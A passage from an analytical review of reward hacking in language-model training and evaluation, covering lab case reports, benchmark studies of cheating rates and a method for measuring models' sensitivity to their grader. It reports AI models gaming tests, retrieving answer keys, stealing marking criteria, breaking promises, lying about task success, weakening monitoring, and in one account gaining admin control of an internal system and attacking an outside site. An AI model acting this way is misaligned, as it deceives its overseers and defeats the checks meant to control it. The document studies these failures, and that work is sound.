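| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who compared only total pass rates would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. In that run, the share of clean passes fell sharply late in training, though the total pass rate could remain high. A shorter run would not have shown this decline.

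The team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so the policy may have learned shortcuts that the monitor does not recognise. Some of the flagged attempts may also have succeeded without the shortcut. The comparison is still good evidence that the grader had a large effect, but it is weaker evidence about hidden flaws because the team already knew about this kind of shortcut.

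OpenAI has reported hacks of coding tests too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces extracts, published by Baker and colleagues in March 2025, from the reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one, the model notices that the tests only call the main program and check what it returns, and decides to skip the simulation it should have run. In another, it considers making a verification function always return "true". The extracts clearly show the models reasoning about what the grader checked, but they do not establish whether a smaller run had missed the same flaws.

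Rogero, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also describes a more serious case at OpenAI. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software-management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company withdrew the models' access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they launched coordinated attacks on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

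Here too, a new exploit followed a repair. The models had spent two months successfully using such vulnerabilities, and patching the first ones did not remove what they had learned. That learning is a more likely explanation for the second exploit than scale, because optimisation power can't have grown much in a few days.

### Models as graders

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers to mathematics problems, for code that passed tests, and for using the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team avoided using a neural network as the grader because it had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to hacking during large-scale RL, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

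Fixed rules can't judge whether a reply to an everyday question is helpful, so the team did use reward models for such questions when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the model would not learn to favour long ones. The last stage of RL had 1,700 steps, but the team used the preference rewards only in the final 400, because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking.

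In effect, DeepSeek treated a reward model as safe for a limited amount of optimisation. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' curves, in which the true reward rises and then falls. It also suggests that a reward can look sound in a short run and fail in a longer one, though the longer run might only have exploited familiar flaws more heavily. DeepSeek's preference for rules is harder to interpret as evidence because reasoning problems and everyday questions differ in many ways besides how they are graded.

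A grader can also do very well on ordinary answers but fail during RL. *Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses simulated phone apps to send messages, update contacts and answer questions. Its grader compares the assistant's actions with a reference solution. Fixed rules check details that must match exactly, such as which email the assistant replied to, while a language model judges the wording of messages.

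To test this grader, the team altered the reference solutions in ways that should or should not matter and checked that the grader responded correctly. It also compared the grader's decisions with human labels on 450 attempts by various models. The grader agreed with the labels on 98% of the attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

When the team used an initial version of the grader as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it. In search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, and the policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated fragments of code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, and the grader accepted a long, convoluted series of conditional statements that never named anyone. The team added a general check on message style, which stopped the hacking in later experiments.

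It is unclear whether the team tested the grader on the 450 attempts before or after discovering the exploit, but the test could easily have missed it either way. The attempts came from models working on the benchmark, and a model is unlikely to write page-long conditional statements unless training has rewarded it for doing so. Even if the attempts were a fair sample of the policy's behaviour, finding no examples of a hack among 450 would show only that its rate was probably below about 0.7%. The team notes that altering the reference solutions catches only problems that somebody has anticipated.

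Something similar happened when the Qwen team trained models to build web pages. *The Verification Horizon*, the team's paper, describes judges that score a page from screenshots, sometimes together with the code. To test one such judge, the team compared its scores for eight models on 671 tasks with human judgments. The two rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. During RL, however, policies learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the scores from this type of judge. The team switched to a judge that clicks buttons and fills in forms on the finished page. This gave better results on held-out tasks, and code length stayed stable.

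Ranking eight models is much easier than scoring individual pages. In head-to-head comparisons of pages, the first judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. A judge can still rank the models correctly if its errors on individual pages average out, but RL pushes the model toward the pages that the judge scores too high.

### Rewards for pleasing users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several simultaneous changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

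Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Most tests before release were also encouraging, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The rollout finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

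The small user trial missed the flaw, and a larger one might well have missed it too, because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers, who judged the behaviour more directly, came closest to noticing the problem. There is also little sign that a stronger optimiser caused the flaw, since the main change was to the reward.

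OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another case, in which the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, but the increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

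ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses had nearly 80 times as many mentions each as other responses. OpenAI then compared RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured the outputs with those words in 76% of the audited datasets.

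Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of creatures rose by almost the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks that the habit carried over during RL and that the company then reinforced it by training later models on outputs that contained it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

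Several generations of models had changed by then, so the case does involve a kind of growth. But the habit was already visible in the first measurements, and OpenAI underestimated it. A quirk that seems charming in one answer can become irritating when training keeps rewarding it. By the time OpenAI removed the reward, its effects had already entered the data for the next model, so removing a faulty reward may not be enough to remove the behavior.

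### Does longer training make a model follow its grader?

These cases concern particular hacks and don't show whether RL also teaches a model a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. Such a habit is difficult to detect from ordinary behaviour because, when the grader rewards good work, a model that aims for a high grade will do the same thing as one that aims to help the user.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They call the tendency reward-seeking and define it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

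To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as company style guides, news articles and training manuals. About 4,600 documents might describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and a similar number might describe users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model received documents with the preferences swapped. No document showed an AI acting on a preference, so the models could not imitate the behaviour.

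The researchers first tried to teach models one party's preference at a time, but this failed because the models tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing. The researchers also decided against stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might not believe the prompt or might realise that it was being tested.

Let R₁ be the share of programs that use list comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't, and R₂ the share when users prefer them and the grader doesn't. If R₁ − R₂ is positive, the model sides with the grader. The researchers mainly report the difference in log-odds,

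ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)],

so that shares close to 0% or 100% don't distort the comparison. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 96%.

They checked the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The main exception was the version trained to please the user, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way.

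A second check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by RL until they hacked their coding tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the increase suggests that the models had become more sensitive to graders in general.

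Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and, for each, set the preferences of four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Testing each preference in both directions brought the total to 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

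Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at the late checkpoint than at the early one, no matter which party the grader disagreed with. When two of the other parties disagreed, the model's preference for one over the other changed comparatively little between checkpoints. Those preferences would probably have grown too if the late checkpoint were merely better at absorbing documents or more responsive to authority in general. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

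The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so:

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
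| Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, its odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled. The same belief multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. That is partly encouraging, because the model could behave honestly, but its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

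The study is limited to one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers needed many attempts to find a reliable recipe for the documents. Fine-tuning may also have changed more in the models than the intended beliefs. The researchers examined several alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints reason for longer and so have more chances to recall the documents, but found none that accounted for the results.

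Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found its model Claude Fable 5 internally represents more hackable and less hackable training environments differently. This difference grew during training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward, which suggests the representation was helping it score well.

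These results suggest that RL can make a model more attentive to its grader, which EleutherAI's experiment could not show. If so, a small run made before the model became more attentive would underestimate how often it would exploit any flaw it could notice. The results don't show a longer run discovering a particular flaw, because the o3 researchers themselves supplied the beliefs about the grader.

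### Must the grader keep improving?

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than producing one. Any grader captures only part of what people want, and stronger policies are better at exploiting what it misses. Eventually the grader stops giving useful guidance, either because the policy hacks it or because nearly every attempt passes. The team concludes from its experience that no fixed reward can remain effective as policies improve, so developers must keep improving the grader as well.

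The paper says that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking, and cites Skalse and colleagues in support. But their theorem is about whether flaws exist, not whether a model will learn to exploit them during training. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, an imperfect grader can keep favouring correct answers.

The practical argument is stronger. A good grader should be cheap enough to use millions of times, reflect what the user wants, and be hard to manipulate. The Qwen team argues that most existing graders meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to manipulate, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language models can assess more of what the user wants but are easier to manipulate, and human experts are too slow and expensive.

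The team had difficulty building a reliable grader for whole software projects. It gave an AI agent a description of the project and the finished code, and asked it to decide how well the code met the description. Early versions of this judge often read the code without running it, and so approved programs that looked plausible but didn't work. Others repaired bugs before giving a score, or gave reasons to disregard failed tests. After several revisions to its instructions, the judge picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, compared with 58% for the first revision. A further, more detailed set of instructions reduced this to 60%.

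Graders can improve, but not simply by adding more rules. Whether they must improve as fast as the policy is less certain. The bug-fixing monitor needed regular updates, and the judge that operated web pages worked better than the static ones. But both comparisons changed the grader while training the same kind of policy, so they show only that a better grader helps. To show that a grader becomes inadequate as policies grow stronger, the team would need to use the same grader with policies of different strengths.

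### What laboratory reports leave out

Some of these cases bear on the claim much more directly than others. In the table, an "earlier test" means any smaller run, trial or check that came before the hack became a problem.

| Case | What grew | Did the flaw pass an earlier test? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Training steps and turns per attempt | Probably: other routes to the answer remained after the first repair |
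| Qwen-Turbo without the monitor | Training steps | Partly: the shortcuts were known, but the worst damage came late |
| OpenAI's coding tests, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear: the extracts show only a hack |
| OpenAI's internal system, 2026 | Very little between the two exploits | No evidence: a hack that followed a patch |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Training steps with a reward model | Probably: short use seemed acceptable, longer use did not |
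| Gaia2 | Training steps | Unclear: the order of events is uncertain |
| Qwen's web-page judge | Training steps | Possibly: the judge ranked models well |
| GPT-4o | Number of reward signals and users | Yes, but the user trial shared the reward's flaw |
| Goblins | Successive models | No: early measurements revealed the habit |

In most of the cases where developers clearly scaled something up, they trained for longer. No case isolates the effect of model size. The Qwen3-Coder-Next and DeepSeek-R1 cases best fit the claim that reward hacks tend to appear when training is scaled up, and the evidence for both is mostly each team's own description of what happened.

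A larger problem is that laboratories seldom publish accounts of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose developers scale up 1,000 training runs and a new hack appears in 100 of them. If they describe half of the runs with hacks but only 2% of the others, they will publish 50 accounts of hacking and 18 of uneventful training. Hacks will appear in 74% of the published accounts but only 10% of the runs. These figures are invented, but published accounts will overstate how common hacks are whenever laboratories are more likely to report a run with a hack than one without. EleutherAI did publish an account of how hard it was to get models to hack, which is unusual, but it is a research group that was trying to produce hacking, not a company reporting on its products.

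There is also a bias in the other direction, because a laboratory can report only the hacks it notices. OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for two months before a crash revealed it. The goblins were unusually easy to count once someone thought to search for the word. A model that learned to write slightly more persuasive but less accurate answers would leave no such obvious trace. Developers may also prefer not to publish hacks they haven't fixed, which could explain why so many of these accounts end with a successful repair.

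The explanations also deserve some caution, because developers usually work out the cause afterwards from whatever records they kept. OpenAI published its account of GPT-4o within a week of the rollback and called its explanation an early assessment. The update had also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, so the new reward may not have been the whole cause. The goblin investigation is more convincing about the cause, because OpenAI compared outputs from the same tasks and could see which reward favoured the creatures.

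The reports are good evidence that hacks can appear late in training and that repairs can leave related hacks possible, but they don't show how often either happens. To find out, a laboratory would have to record every large run, including those where no hack appeared, and check whether each hack was already present in earlier, smaller runs.

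## Do more capable models hack more often, and is scale the reason?

Outside researchers seldom see a laboratory's training runs, but they can test the finished models. If models find flaws in larger runs that they miss in smaller ones, we might expect newer and more capable models to hack more. Rogero's September 2026 survey of the evidence found that hacks have clearly become more sophisticated, but results on whether models hack more often are mixed.

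Early hacks were simple. In one, a simulated boat circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. In March 2026, by contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. The most serious known case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models in July 2026.

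These examples fit the argument that difficult hacks become possible as models gain skill. But there is no agreed way to measure how sophisticated a hack is, and people tend to publish the most striking cases. The systems also had different opportunities to hack, since the one playing the boat game had no internet to search. How often models hack is easier to compare, at least when they take the same test.

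### How often models hack

In June 2025, METR published results for a task in which a model had to speed up some training code. Rogero reports that the model hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt made no difference, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer probably intended.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gives a similar figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of a set of tasks called MirrorCode. In some cases it made elaborate attempts to steal the marking criteria from the testing software. The tasks and models were different, so the similar figures don't show that the tendency to hack stayed the same in between.

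Other studies gave several models the same tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. For example, a test for a prime-checking function might require it to classify 7 as not prime. The prompt included an instruction to follow the description, so the models could pass only by cheating.

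*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build whole programs, from a small data-format reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. The paper measured hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave models data-processing and programming tasks with natural shortcuts, and logged every command. In one attempt, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries. It found the answers in a folder that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied them.

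In June 2026, the coding company Cursor audited attempts to fix real bugs. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for cases where the model had retrieved the existing fix. Cursor also compared several models' scores with and without access to the web and to each project's history.

The newest figures come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In it, agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using.

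Two evaluators have also reported hacking that they found while measuring models' abilities. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system within set rules, and published the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

| Source | Tasks and models | What counted as a hack | Result |
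|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Impossible coding tasks, eight models | Any pass | More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 programs, several coding agents and models | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | More capable models had smaller gaps |
| Thaman | Four kinds of multi-step task, 13 models | Any of six kinds of exploit in the logs | 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, up to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
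| Jain | Real bug fixes, 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 | Retrieving the known fix | 63% of Opus 4.8's successes; much more common in newer Claude models than in older ones |
| METR | Software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier public models | Exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate on METR's standard set-up |
| AISI | Cybersecurity exercises, five models | Going outside the task's scope or rules | All five tried to cheat, with no clear trend by ability |
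| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios, 20 models | Fooling the scorer, defeating the task's purpose or crossing a boundary | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |

In Gray Swan's test, the seven models with the lowest hacking rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had some of the highest rates. Since OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, someone might conclude from these results alone that ability reduces hacking. They would probably conclude the opposite if they saw only Cursor's results for Claude.

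### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the task has an honest solution. Suppose a model tries to solve each task honestly and considers a hack only if that fails. The share of attempts that researchers record as hacks is then

(1 − s) · w · k · d,

where s is the chance of solving the task honestly, w is the chance that a stuck model tries to hack, k is the chance that the hack works, and d is the chance that the researchers detect it.

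Suppose two models are equally willing to hack when stuck (w = 40%) and researchers detect every hack. The weaker model has a 50% chance of solving the task honestly and a 50% chance of making a hack work. For the stronger model, both chances are 90%. The weaker model then hacks in 10% of attempts and the stronger one in 3.6%. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, s is zero for both, and the rates rise to 20% and 36%.

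So *ImpossibleBench* and *SpecBench* could reach opposite conclusions about the same models. Competence reduces hacking mainly by letting a model solve the task legitimately. That can't happen on impossible tasks, but every *SpecBench* task has a reference solution that passes both sets of tests. In AISI's most extreme case, the task was also impossible, because of a configuration mistake. The model kept looking for ways to cheat and eventually set off a security alert.

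How a study defines a hack matters just as much. Zhao and colleagues' gap between visible and hidden test results includes honest mistakes, because an agent that builds every feature properly but fails to make them work together will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. One agent did cheat, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But stronger models may have smaller gaps mainly because they are better engineers. EleutherAI's researchers had also found that many apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs.

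Cursor's definition has the opposite problem. It counts looking up a published fix as a hack, although that is a sensible thing for a programmer to do when repairing software. Looking it up is a hack only because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can work out the fix itself. NIST, the US standards agency, says more generally that an evaluation has to capture its evaluator's intent. Gray Swan's agent that deleted another team's file may not have been trying to fool a grader.

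Tests also differ in how many opportunities they give models to hack. Thaman reran the tasks with stricter checks, protected files and other changes that made shortcuts harder. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed. So a model that rarely hacks in one test may have had few opportunities to do so.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible tasks under Zhong and colleagues' loosest prompt, but on 1% under their strictest, which told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. Prompting helped much less in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven agents hacked in 57.1% of runs, and telling them to produce valid work lowered this rate by 6.2 percentage points.

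Unlike the others, the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt gave the model an alternative to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the attempt by asking for human help on a harder set of tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. How models rank can therefore depend on whether the test lets them give up.

### When hacks inflate the measure of ability

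Comparing hacking with ability is also partly circular, because successful hacks can raise the score that researchers use to measure ability. METR normally summarises ability by a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
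|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. If researchers plotted hacking against the last one, a model would appear further to the right simply because it hacked more.

Cursor found the same problem on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks. When Cursor blocked access to the web and the project's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer scored lower under both conditions but lost more, so ability alone doesn't explain which models benefit most from retrieving the answer.

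The size of the drop also shows that models sometimes hack even when they aren't stuck, contrary to the assumption behind the simple formula. According to the auditor, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, which accounts for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Blocking access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could probably have fixed about three-quarters of those bugs on its own. If the restrictions also made honest work harder, the true share is even higher.

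### More effort from the same model

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of scale, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. But some of these studies gave the same model more time to think or more attempts, which increases optimisation at test time without changing the training.

Cursor ran several models at different levels of reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs in several programming languages. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when Cursor cut off access to existing fixes.

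| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 5.2 | – |
| Medium | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| High | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Very high | 5.1 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Maximum | 4.3 | 9.1 | – |

The losses are generally larger at the highest effort levels, though they don't rise steadily and differences of a point or two could be chance. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to search for the fix. Jain adds that hacking attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

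Zhao and colleagues studied agents that kept revising a program against the same visible tests. The gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests didn't disappear with more rounds of revision, and the largest gaps often grew. Extra rounds gave the agents time to repair real faults, but also to add fixes that satisfied only the visible tests.

These results support the idea that a stronger search exploits a given flaw more. They are weaker evidence about training runs, because the model may already have learned the hack and only need time to carry it out.

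### Other explanations for new hacks

Much of the variation in how often models hack must come from something other than ability. Across Thaman's 13 models, success rate correlates only weakly with exploit rate (about 0.26). Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 each succeeded on about 88% of tasks, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%, respectively.

#### Harder tasks

Developers and evaluators give newer models harder tasks, so hacking could increase even if newer models were no more inclined to hack. If this is the explanation, each model should hack more on harder tasks, and old and new models should hack about equally on the same task.

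The evidence for the first prediction is strong. Thaman made a harder version of each task, with more data or tighter limits but the same available shortcuts. Successful honest attempts took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. All 13 models hacked more on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant on its own.

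*SpecBench* found a similar effect for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and longer programs also leave more room for honest mistakes.

The second prediction fails for Claude in Cursor's tests. On the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when it could no longer retrieve fixes, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because the tasks should, if anything, have been easier for the newer model.

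#### More and newer training environments

A training environment is a set of tasks with tools and a grader. Each new environment adds its own flaws, so a model trained in more environments can learn more hacks even if neither its size nor the number of attempts per environment increases.

Under the earlier software model, this effect could be large. Doubling the attempts reveals only k·ln(2) new flaws, or about 0.69k, but doubling the number of similar environments, with the same attempts in each, doubles the total number of flaws that training finds. In a run that has already found many flaws, the extra environments would reveal far more new ones than the extra attempts would.

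If this explanation is right, a model's hacks should match the flaws in its training environments, and a different model trained in the same environments should learn similar hacks. Composer 2.5's large drop is consistent with this, and so is the habit Gui observed of searching for official fixes that were no longer there. But developers don't publish full lists of their environments and the flaws in them, so outsiders can't check the prediction properly. It would be useful to train an older model in a newer model's environments and compare the two models' hacks.

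#### A habit learned in training

RL may teach a general habit of looking for shortcuts rather than a collection of separate tricks. If so, hacking should appear in unrelated tasks, including some the model could have solved honestly, and models of the same size should hack at different rates depending on their training.

Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best evidence that something other than model size can make models hack more often. The two have the same architecture and pretraining, with 671 billion parameters each, so size can't explain the difference between them. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by RL. V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a large difference in all four kinds of task.

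RL may not explain the whole gap either. R1-Zero went straight from the base model into RL, without V3's training on examples of how an assistant should behave. That training may have discouraged shortcuts in V3. Thaman therefore treats the comparison as strong evidence about two complete training methods rather than a test of RL alone.

Opus 4.8 looked up many bugs that it could probably have fixed, and agents in *BAITBENCH* frequently submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Both findings also suggest a habit. AISI found no correlation between ability and attempted cheating, and concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour.

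Habit and scale partly overlap as explanations for hacking, since a longer RL run gives a habit more time to form. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's attention to the grader grew during a single run, which is consistent with both explanations.

#### Closer scrutiny

Hacks may also seem more common because researchers have started looking for them. If so, auditors who reread older transcripts should find hacks that earlier counts missed, and the apparent increase should disappear when the same detection method is used on old and new transcripts.

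In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity exercises. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. Kouremetis cites an audit by NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar set of exercises, and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Closer reading could easily explain a good part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the studies used different models and the NIST figure includes failed attempts.

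A monitor that relies on what models write about their own behaviour would miss many hacks, and how many it missed would vary by model. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the hacks by models with readable reasoning came with an explicit justification. AISI found that models often didn't discuss their cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

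Cursor's comparison of scores largely avoids this problem because it measures how far a model's score falls when access is removed, whether or not anyone recognises the individual hacks. The drop was larger for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.6, and better detection can't explain that increase.

#### Training against known hacks

Developers also penalise the hacks they find, which lowers hacking rates. Familiar hacks should therefore decline sharply from one model generation to the next, and unfamiliar ones much less.

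Several measurements fit the first half of that prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited shortcuts in 3.9% of Thaman's cases, while the later Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so in none. Gray Swan reports rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These drops would be hard to explain if greater scale always meant more hacking. But better general training in good behaviour would also produce them, and developers rarely disclose enough to tell the two explanations apart.

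For unfamiliar hacks, a low rate in one test has often not carried over to another. Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, but its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to hack in most attempts at the early MirrorCode tasks. Both the model and the tasks changed, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. In a more direct example from Kouremetis, strong warnings in the prompt reduced overall cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

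Across these comparisons, training methods and task difficulty seem to matter more than ability itself. Longer RL could still be the underlying cause of some of these differences, but no one can tell until developers publish results from models trained in the same environments for different lengths of time.

### What a low rate can hide

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is much lower than the figures from 2025, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. But at that rate, the model would still hack 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. The scenarios also cover only the shortcuts that Gray Swan thought to include or that its graders can recognise.

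Evidence from ordinary use is harder to collect than test results. Rogero cites an August 2026 study by Transluce, a research organisation, which examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In nearly 2% of them, the agent lied about whether a task had succeeded or weakened monitoring in a way that was flagrant or had serious consequences. This rate isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

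A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, and Anthropic warns that it can make models look safer than they are.

Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 30% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, its average measured rate will be

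0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%,

a quarter of its rate when it sees no sign of a test.

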